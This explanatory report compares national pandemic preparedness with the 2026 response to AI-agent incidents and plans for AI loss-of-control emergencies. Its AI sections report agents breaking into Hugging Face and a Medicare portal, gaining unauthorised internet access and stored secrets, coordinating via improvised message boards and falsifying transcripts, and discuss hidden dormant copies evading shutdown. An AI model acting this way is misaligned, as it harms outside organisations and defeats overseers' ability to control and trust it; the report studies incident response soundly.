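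The assumption was more reasonable for influenza than it looks now. Influenza usually passes from person to person faster than the original strain of COVID-19 did, so contact tracers have less time to intervene. In 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised against routine contact tracing in an influenza pandemic. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed with the criticism, because he thought the country also needed a practical plan for when containment failed.

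Hallett found five flaws in the way Britain assessed risk:

- Officials relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and on how likely it was.
- They planned to deal with illness and death rather than to prevent the disease from spreading.
- They paid too little attention to how one emergency sets off others, including through the government's own response.
- They neglected long-term risks, such as poor public health, and the people whom the disease or the response would hurt most.
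- They did not connect the assessment of risk to what the country could actually do, such as testing and tracing.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the assessments, replied that her staff lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. But one more scenario, for a new coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza, would have exposed most of the gap.

### The measures nobody had rehearsed

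In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic causing 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers set it in the seventh week of the pandemic, when it would have been too late for containment, so the exercise could not test whether Britain could contain an outbreak.

Eight months earlier, officials had rehearsed their response to a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice. The scenario began with three patients who had MERS, a deadlier relative of SARS, and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed quarantine, isolation in hotels and South Korea's experience. They listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, but nobody was assigned to carry them out. The department later partly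 completed some of them, but never produced the briefing or planned for quarantine.

Britain therefore prepared separately for rare, dangerous infections and for a pandemic. For rare, dangerous infections, health workers routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them, but only in small numbers. England's specialist centres for airborne infections had eight beds in total. For a pandemic, officials expected millions of cases and planned hardly any testing or tracing. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* statement, no system of testing, tracing and isolation that could expand quickly existed when the pandemic began. Minutes of the government's scientific advisory group for 18 February 2020 record that Public Health England could handle about five new cases a week and hoped to reach 50.

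No one had planned for a lockdown either. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said the Treasury had never considered what would happen if the whole population stayed at home for months, and that he knew of no Western finance ministry that had. Officials noted in November 2018 and again a year later that the 2011 strategy needed a "refresh", but they had only minor changes in mind.

When the virus arrived, ministers neither followed the strategy nor adapted it. On 23 March 2020 they ordered people to stay at home. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that lockdown was an improvised measure, with no guidelines for when to use it and no clear expectation of what it would achieve. Britain had no large reserve of laboratories and contact tracers to improvise with, whereas New York had a harbour full of boats.

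### South Korea after MERS, Taiwan after SARS

In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea from the Middle East. It spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38, and officials quarantined about 17,000. After the outbreak, legislators gave health officials wider powers to trace contacts through phone locations and card payments. Regulators gained a way to approve diagnostic tests provisionally in an emergency. Hospitals added isolation rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and public and private laboratories formed a network that could expand testing quickly.

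South Korean officials had also practised for an outbreak very similar to COVID-19. Reuters reported in March 2020 that they had held a tabletop exercise in December 2019 in which a family caught an unidentified pneumonia after a trip to China. Participants worked out how to test for a coronavirus they could not yet identify.

On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, officials met diagnostics companies and asked them to develop a test. The regulator approved the first one eight days later. By March, laboratories could process more than 15,000 samples a day. They needed this capacity because the virus had spread through a church in Daegu. New cases nationwide peaked at about 900 a day at the end of February and fell to around 100 by mid-March, without a national lockdown.

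Taiwan's preparations dated from SARS, which killed dozens of people there in 2003. The government created a permanent command centre and amended its disease law to allow quarantine, fines and the requisition of supplies. On 31 December 2019 officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2020 that officials took one day to link health insurance records to immigration records, so that doctors could see where a patient had travelled.

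In January 2020, Taiwan had 44 million surgical masks, 1.9 million N95 respirators and 1,100 isolation rooms with negative air pressure. The surgical masks amounted to fewer than two per resident. The government banned exports, rationed sales and helped factories raise output from about 2 million masks a day to more than 10 million within a few months. The stockpile mattered mainly because it supplied masks for part of the time factories needed to expand production.

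The table gives approximate official counts of deaths. Two other countries are included because they complicate the comparison.

| | Earlier coronavirus outbreak | Deaths by end of 2020 | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A few imported cases | 73,500 | 1,100 |
| Canada | SARS, 2003 | 15,600 | 410 |
| South Korea | MERS, 2015 | 900 | 17 |
| New Zealand | None | 25 | 5 |
| Taiwan | SARS, 2003 | 7 | 0.3 |

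Countries counted deaths differently, but not differently enough to explain a gap of more than sixtyfold between Britain and South Korea.

The advantage shrank later. By March 2023 South Korea had recorded about 34,000 deaths and Taiwan more than 17,000, or roughly 650 to 750 per million, compared with over 3,000 per million in Britain. Most of the South Korean and Taiwanese deaths came in 2022, after the much more contagious Omicron variant arrived, when many of Taiwan's oldest residents were still not fully vaccinated. Delaying infections was still valuable, because most South Koreans were vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus. Less than 3% of South Korea's deaths up to March 2023 came before the end of 2020, compared with about a third of Britain's.

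### Generic capacity or a better-chosen plan?

An advocate of threat-specific planning can say that South Korea and Taiwan prepared for a coronavirus and then faced one. If the next pandemic had been influenza, Britain might have looked far-sighted. On this view, planners should choose more carefully which threat to prepare for.

But little of what the two governments had built was specific to coronaviruses. Emergency approval of tests, a laboratory network, legal powers to quarantine and a reserve of masks would all help against many infections. The specific part was the test, which companies could design soon after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. It could be produced and used widely because the rest of the system was ready. This combination of generic capacity and one missing element is close to the best one in the earlier worked comparison, and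 it worked because the missing element took weeks to make instead of years.

New Zealand's pandemic plan, like Britain's, was written for influenza, but it included stages called "keep it out" and "stamp it out" before the stage of managing widespread illness. Ministers went well beyond the plan in March 2020, when they closed the border and decided to eliminate the virus, but the plan already included the idea of stopping it. This weakens the case that Britain's main mistake was to choose influenza, and supports Hancock's view that the aim mattered more than the pathogen. Hancock had an interest in saying so, since he could present the aim as inherited, although he had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months.

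Experience of a coronavirus was not enough in Canada either. SARS killed 44 people there, and in response the province of Ontario bought some 55 million N95 respirators. These were a suitable choice, but Ontario failed to maintain the stock. By 2017, more than 80% of the province's emergency supplies had expired, according to its auditor general.

Other differences could account for part of the gap. New Zealand is remote, Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed. But Britain is mostly an island too, so geography made border controls possible but didn't guarantee their use. East Asian publics were used to wearing masks, and people who remembered SARS or MERS may have changed their behaviour before officials asked. Hallett's account of both countries relied heavily on a statement by Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, and she said only that there may be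 lessons to learn from them. Some of the methods would also have met resistance in Britain. South Korean officials published patients' movements in such detail that the country's human rights commission objected.

In this comparison, the most useful preparations were therefore broader than a plan for one virus but narrower than readiness for any emergency.

### Did preparedness scores predict results?

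Five countries are too few to settle the question, and commentators tend to pick striking ones. Statisticians have instead compared many countries, using scores that experts gave each country before the pandemic.

The best-known score is the Global Health Security Index, which rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, among other things. In 2019 the United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th with 54.0, and Taiwan had no score. The United States and Britain then had among the highest death rates of any rich countries in 2020, so on this evidence alone the index looks misleading.

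The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, a large research group, published a more careful test in *The Lancet* in 2022. The group used estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It analysed the share of people who caught the virus and the share of infected people who died separately, because different policies affect each. It adjusted infection rates for factors including season, population density, income, altitude and likely earlier exposure to related coronaviruses, and adjusted fatality rates for age and health.

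The preparedness indices had no meaningful association with infection or fatality rates. Age explained about 47% of the variation between countries in the fatality rate. Most of the variation in infections remained unexplained, but countries where people trusted each other and their government had fewer infections. The group estimated that the world would have had about 13% fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40% fewer if every country had at least its level of trust between people. These estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison of this kind can't establish.

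Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) because many poor countries had recorded only a fraction of their COVID-19 deaths. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the same rate as in a reference country.

An invented example shows how much it matters to correct for age and undercounted deaths. Suppose a well-prepared country has many old people and counts deaths accurately, while a poorly prepared one has few old people and fails to record two in three deaths. Expected deaths are the deaths each country would have at the reference death rates.

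| Deaths per million | Well prepared, older | Poorly prepared, younger |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1,500 | 300 |
| Actual | 1,500 | 900 |
| Expected for its age structure | 2,160 | 592 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 0.69 | 1.52 |

On recorded deaths, the prepared country did five times worse. After both corrections, it did more than twice as well.

Ledesma and colleagues made corrections of this kind, adjusted for income, and found that countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality. The regression coefficient was −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the association.

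Both teams allowed for age, so age cannot be the whole reason they disagree. They measured different outcomes. A country could be average both at preventing infections and at treating patients, yet do slightly better on the two combined, and a study of total deaths would be more likely to detect that. The *Lancet* group also adjusted for more factors, which removes some misleading associations but may remove real benefits too. For example, governments that had dealt with related coronaviruses before were more likely to have prepared for them.

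The source of the death estimates matters even more. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, they did not find the association. All the estimates rely on models for countries without good death records, and modellers may predict deaths partly from the quality of health care. Well-prepared countries tend to have better health care, so the modelling itself can create some of the association. Several members of Ledesma's team had also helped to create the index.

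The two studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. In the second study, the part of the index most strongly associated with mortality was "risk environment", which includes political stability, public confidence in government and infrastructure. This overlaps with the trust and low corruption that stood out in the first study. Formal preparedness, such as having a plan or a laboratory network, was more weakly associated with mortality. As in the Israeli hospital study, these are measures of readiness, and a government with a good laboratory can still decide too late to use it.

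### Preparing for families of pathogens

Nobody can write a plan for every virus. Hallett cites an estimate that mammals and birds carry about 750,000 undiscovered viruses that could infect people. However, the viruses known to infect people belong to only about 25 families, and viruses in the same family often share the features that a vaccine or drug has to target.

In 2018 Barney Graham and Nancy Sullivan, vaccine researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed preparing for outbreaks one virus family at a time. Scientists would choose one or two representative viruses, called prototype pathogens, from each family. They would study the protein the virus uses to enter cells, find a form of it that provokes a strong immune response, and test a vaccine at least in animals. If a related virus then caused an outbreak, they could start from that design.

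The second component is a vaccine platform, a standard method of making vaccines in which only the genetic instructions change. For a messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine, for example, a factory makes strands of mRNA that the body's cells use to produce a viral protein. The factory can use the same equipment and most of the same process whatever the protein.

Both components were ready for COVID-19, partly because of MERS. Graham and his colleagues had found that two small changes to the MERS spike protein held it in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which makes it a better vaccine target. The same changes worked for the new virus. Chinese scientists released the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The American company Moderna settled its vaccine design on 13 January, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Oxford researchers adapted a different platform that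 they had already used for an experimental MERS vaccine.

Like the landing methods from War Plan Orange, the MERS research was done for one named threat and proved very useful against another. MERS had killed fewer than 900 people, so a planner who ranked threats by deaths would hardly have funded the research.

Britain did not begin vaccinating the public until 8 December 2020, so even a very fast vaccine left eleven months in which other measures had to hold back the virus. A suitable platform does not guarantee success either. The German company CureVac used mRNA against the same protein, but its first vaccine was only about 48% effective in its main trial, roughly half the figure for the leading mRNA vaccines, and decades of research on HIV have produced no vaccine at all. The method helps little if the new virus comes from a neglected family. Funders can also lose interest, as when the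 US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million in August 2025.

### Exercise Pegasus and the strategy of 2026

Britain now groups pandemic threats by how they spread. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026), published on 25 March, replaced an influenza strategy that was more than 14 years old. The government now says it does not know what will cause the next pandemic, and names five main routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual contact, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. The strategy's first goal includes preparing and testing response plans for all five in advance.

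Grouping diseases by transmission route and grouping them by virus family serve different purposes. Influenza and coronaviruses belong to different families, so a vaccine for one does not protect against the other. But both spread through the air, so much the same masks, ventilation and isolation rules work for both. A respiratory plan written in 2011 would have covered COVID-19 if it had also included an attempt at containment. The list of routes is also nearly complete, which no list of viruses can be. However, two diseases with the same route may still need different responses. Many people with COVID-19 spread the virus before feeling ill, which made them much harder to isolate in time than SARS patients.

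Exercise Pegasus tested the approach between September and November 2025. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) calls it the largest non-military national exercise in the country's history. According to the health department's statement to Parliament, *Pandemic Preparedness*, the exercise used an enterovirus rather than influenza or a coronavirus. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Participants worked through the disease's emergence and containment before the stage of widespread illness, whereas Cygnus had started in the seventh week of the pandemic. Judging by the pilots who trained with varied failures, an unfamiliar disease is probably better practice than another influenza pandemic.

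The full findings are due in winter 2026, so outsiders cannot yet tell how well the participants performed. Ministers say the lessons will apply to other diseases and routes of transmission, but one scenario cannot show that. They also planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

Some of the new commitments closely match what Britain lacked in 2020. Pharmacy Business reported that the UK Health Security Agency will build a contact tracing system in advance and stockpile protective equipment. Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy* also lists a greater ability to extend testing to the whole population. The government has also opened an mRNA vaccine factory with Moderna at Harwell, near Oxford. It says the strategy is backed by around £1 billion, which is under 0.3% of the £376 billion it estimates it will have spent because of COVID-19. The programme would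 therefore pay for itself if it reduced the cost of one similar pandemic by that proportion.

Most of this has been promised but not yet done. The actions apply to England and run until 2030. The UK government said in its *UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) that it would finish the respiratory plan first and then adapt it to the other routes of transmission. This order is sensible, but adapting a respiratory plan to diseases spread by mosquitoes may repeat the old assumption that a plan for one disease will work for another. The government is also working with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that starts from the country's response capabilities and checks them against a wider range of scenarios. This is effectively capability-based planning, and it would address the fifth of Hallett's flaws.

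The strategy's critics are more concerned about how ministers will choose between measures. The Faculty of Public Health (FPH, 2026) wants the government to be more open about trade-offs, such as the one between keeping schools open and slowing transmission. It also wants officials to design plans with the affected communities and to prepare for misinformation. The *Lancet* findings on trust give some support to the last two requests, but they don't show that consultation or better communication would raise trust enough to matter.

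## How emergency response worked in the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. The models were working as AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The companies were training or testing them and had not meant them to attack real organisations. The harm was tiny compared with that of a pandemic, but the companies and their victims still had to notice that something was wrong, warn each other and decide what to shut down, as responders do in most emergencies.

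### Hugging Face, July 2026

While trying to pass a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The sequence of events below combines OpenAI's August technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Early sign | An OpenAI team notices agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
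| 27 June | Early sign | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the hacking test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Partial containment | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Decision | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Occurrence | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Public disclosure | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI system |
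| 17 July | Contact | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Detection | An alert about its own systems leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Notification | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Public disclosure | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | Containment | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved and its relatives |

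Hugging Face's ordinary security measures worked fairly well. Its staff closed the flaws, cancelled the stolen access keys, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in forensic specialists and told the police. They would have done the same after an attack by human hackers, and they did it without knowing which model they were dealing with. But the intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests its weekend cover had been too thin.

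The response also needed a less ordinary tool, an AI model that would analyze records of an attack. The agents had left more than 17,000 recorded events, too many for people to read quickly. When staff gave the records to commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident. As in the earlier worked comparison, this was a missing element that responders could supply during the incident, but Hugging Face had the advantage of hosting such models as its business, and a hospital might not have been able to do the same.

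### Why OpenAI did not stop the tests sooner

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, also emphasizes these failures.

The response of 5 and 6 July is the most instructive because it was competent by normal standards. Staff preserved the evidence, cancelled access keys, blocked the flaws they had found and reported one to the software's maker. But the incident response leaders did not realise that agents had been messaging each other, or why that mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents had reached the internet again. Later that day they set up a new message board.

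Staff had treated the episode as a server fault, but the agents still tended to look for ways round a block. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks when the earlier message board was available. Blocking one route therefore had much the same weakness as adding side armour to the Humvee.

The two companies then found the connection almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff came across Hugging Face access keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. It had already cancelled two of the keys while dealing with its own intrusion (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server. If its investigators had found that name by 17 July, and the companies had compared technical evidence when they spoke that day, they might have made the connection three days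 earlier.

Those days mattered because the tests were still running. On 19 July agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys.

OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If the alert had taken another half hour to reach them, staff following this rule would have paused the tests at about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that the rule would have covered that alert and that staff could have stopped all the tests at once. In August OpenAI was still building the tools to halt all tests of a given kind.

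OpenAI also says its current monitoring system, which checks agents' actions and written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but the company is judging its own system against an incident it already understands. Even an earlier alert would not have been enough. On 27 June staff received an alert, investigated it, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. The new rule seems more valuable than the new monitoring system because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

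### Pausing a model as containment

Switching off the models took longer than stopping the tests. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, and had locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down another version that staff had overlooked.

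A company that wants to pause a model therefore needs an up-to-date list of every copy and descendant, and of who is using each. Keeping this list is dull administrative work, similar to tracking a stockpile, and it has to be done beforehand.

The pause was also easy to order, because the main model was a research prototype that only a few employees used, and OpenAI reported no effect on its products. The decision would be much harder if the model were answering customers' questions or running part of a hospital's records system, since the pause itself could then cause an emergency. The July response doesn't show how fast OpenAI would withdraw a model that millions of people depended on.

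OpenAI also postponed the launch of a new model over safety concerns a few days after the Australian breaches became public, according to *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report from Știrile ProTV that draws on the BBC. The delay was a precaution against future incidents and did nothing to contain the past ones.

### Reading the agents' records

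OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days at its offices examining what the agents had done. Two were staff members of METR, a research group that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

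The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. Emergency investigators are used to missing records and faulty memories, but the subject of an inquiry can seldom edit the main record of what happened.

Investigators with different records also disagreed about the agents' motive. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from an outside server the agents had used, and inferred that they wanted to steal the test answers (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). METR could read the agents' reasoning and thought they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face could expel the agents without knowing their motive, but OpenAI needed to know it to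 predict what similar agents would try next.

METR did not examine OpenAI's response, which was outside its remit, so the account of who decided what on 27 June and 5 July comes from OpenAI, with some checking by CrowdStrike, a security company OpenAI had hired. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it notes. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting choices. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate or review the worst ones.

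### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent looking for figures on public health spending opened non-public files in a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Dates for the incident come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents released in November.

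| Date | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Occurrence | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | Detection | OpenAI logs the breach |
| 10 September | Notification | OpenAI emails a publicly listed government address |
| 11 September | Notification | Officials see the email |
| Late September | Public disclosure | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |
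| 6 October | Inquiry | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

The government learned of the breach after 84 days. OpenAI had found it some time in August, 44 to 55 days after it happened and 29 to 40 days before the government knew. The company found it only because the Hugging Face incident had led staff to look back through earlier training.

By August there was probably nothing left to stop. The main job was to tell the portal's owner about the breach, and doing that takes no knowledge of AI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

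Until 10 September the government had no reason to check for damage or repair the weakness. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Waiting for certainty might have been defensible if the government had already known it had a problem.

OpenAI had better contacts in the Australian government than a public inbox. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But the government was also slow. The message took days to reach its cyber security centre, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Neither side seems to have had a named contact for this purpose, or the alternates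 that FEMA recommends.

The delay did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Albanese called the breach minor. If the agent had copied medical records, the patients would not have known for almost three months.

Kwon said OpenAI now notifies those affected even when it has incomplete information. About a week before the hearing, it had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is much faster than 84 days, but it is only one case, and the company was about to face questions from parliament. OpenAI partly credits real-time monitoring of models in training, which speeds up both detection and notification.

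Finding old incidents remains expensive. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data in a review that goes back to November 2025. The search uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. A small developer with the same problem could not afford a search on that scale, so it would have to keep fewer or better-organised records, or catch incidents as they happened.

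### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April. At least 91 days therefore passed between the earliest test and the public disclosure. The delay shows that either detection or disclosure was slow, but not which.

Anthropic has also had to search old records. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that after the Hugging Face incident the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breaches of Australian government websites. This is reassuring if the search was good, but outsiders can't easily judge that.

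Both companies told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to a Czech report based on Reuters (ČT24, *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*). On 10 November the Australian government said it would make reporting compulsory.

### Which functions were missing or slow

The table leaves out Anthropic's case, because two dates are too few to judge the separate functions.

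| Kind | Function | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | A known contact | Worked, once OpenAI had a reason to call | Missing |
| Generic | A duty to notify | Made little difference, since both companies disclosed quickly | Missing |
| Generic | Authority to halt work | Slow, with unclear responsibility | Not tested |
| Generic | Public communication | Fast | Slow |
| AI-specific | Attributing actions to a model | Slow, a week after the intrusion ended | Not possible for the victim, which had noticed nothing |
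| AI-specific | Reading agents' records | Hours for Hugging Face, weeks for OpenAI | Slow, 44 to 55 days |
| AI-specific | Pausing training or access | Ten days to complete | Not tested |

Generic preparation would have prevented much of the delay in Australia. With a named official to call and a firm deadline, OpenAI could have cut the 29 to 40 days to one or two. Generic preparation would not have shortened the earlier period, before anyone had found the breach, because finding it required someone to read the agents' records.

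The two kinds are harder to separate in the Hugging Face case. Someone at OpenAI could have stopped the tests on 27 June, and authority to stop work is a generic emergency function. But using it depended on threat-specific knowledge, and staff didn't use it because they did not understand what the agents' behaviour meant.

According to OpenAI, the behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, which makes it a surprise of kind. The company is adding a protocol for such behaviour to its existing incident plan. In all-hazards terms, the protocol is a hazard annex, with defined triggers for raising the alarm and clearer rules about who can pause work.

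Slow attribution could have had worse consequences than it did. Hugging Face announced an attack by an AI system on 16 July but did not know whose system it was until 20 July. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. A government that guessed wrongly during those four days might have started such a crisis over an American company's test. Hugging Face avoided this by saying that it did not know which model the attacker had used.

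### What nobody had to do

These are the best-documented incidents of the year, but they may not be typical. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. The incidents OpenAI disclosed to those organisations may include cases where notification worked perfectly and nobody wrote about it, and other incidents may remain undiscovered.

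None of the three incidents was a mass emergency. Hospitals stayed open, and nobody had to move people or supplies. The companies' own staff, with a few consultants, handled most of the response. The incidents therefore can't show whether a government could coordinate hundreds of organisations during an AI emergency, and disaster researchers expect the worst difficulties in that coordination.

The incidents also fell short of loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. OpenAI held the models on its own computers and could switch them off once it knew they were responsible. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it could not rule out that the attacker was using an open-weight model. If the attacker had been using one, copies could have been running on computers worldwide, and no company could have paused them.

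## Plans for AI emergencies: by threat or by capability

Most plans for AI emergencies are meant for cases where the developer has lost control of a model or the harm is already spreading, which are worse than the cases of 2026. Nobody has yet tried these plans in an emergency that severe, so readers can judge them only by their design.

### Plans for one danger at a time

The oldest plans come from AI developers. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A framework lists dangers, sets a threshold of model capability for each, and states the precautions the company will take when a model reaches it. Anthropic's thresholds cover help with weapons of mass destruction and AI that does AI research by itself.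 OpenAI's cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. These plans are threat-specific, so a danger missing from the list has no threshold or precautions.

The main attraction of such commitments is that people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Telling when a model has reached a threshold is harder. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached one, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution.

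A company can also rewrite its own plan. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks had not done so.

Safety frameworks mostly aim to prevent emergencies. Zhang and colleagues liken their own interest to caring more about fire-resistant buildings than about fire escapes. A typical framework gives much more detail on when to tighten security around a model than on what to do after it escapes.

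In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach across the industry to raising the alarm. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers, they say, should also rehearse escalating warnings and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

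The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has since proposed a warning scale. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators, such as deception and acquiring resources without authorisation, and sets warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 covers widespread incidents in everyday use, and its criteria include three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

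The July attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests level 1. But the agents took resources without permission, falsified some records and harmed another company, which matches parts of level 4. Officials who classify incidents by where they started could underrate one that spreads beyond a test.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, offers a more detailed plan for containment. He considers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. He thinks a response plan is useful only when control can be regained. For cases where it can't, he wants governments to strengthen infrastructure in advance, so that a future AI system has fewer ways to become unstoppable.

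He then separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately resists control, from accidental ones, in which control fails because systems interact too quickly or people depend on them too much. Accidental incidents call for circuit-breakers, which trip automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading in a crash. Adversarial incidents call for escalation, in which officials authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

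| Severity | Against an adversarial AI system | In an accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| Class 1 | Cutting networks, denying access to computing | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries |

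OpenAI's July response would be Class 0, because the company stopped its agents without restricting anyone else's infrastructure. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Even successful containment may not be enough, because an adversarial system could hide dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices and restart when officials restore the network.

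Under the plan, officials would need to know early whether an incident was adversarial, but Hugging Face and METR disagreed about the agents' motive even after examining their records. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, although he requires very high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown. He also includes dependence on AI that builds up over many years among the accidental cases. A circuit-breaker seems a poor remedy for that, since there would be no sudden change to trip it.

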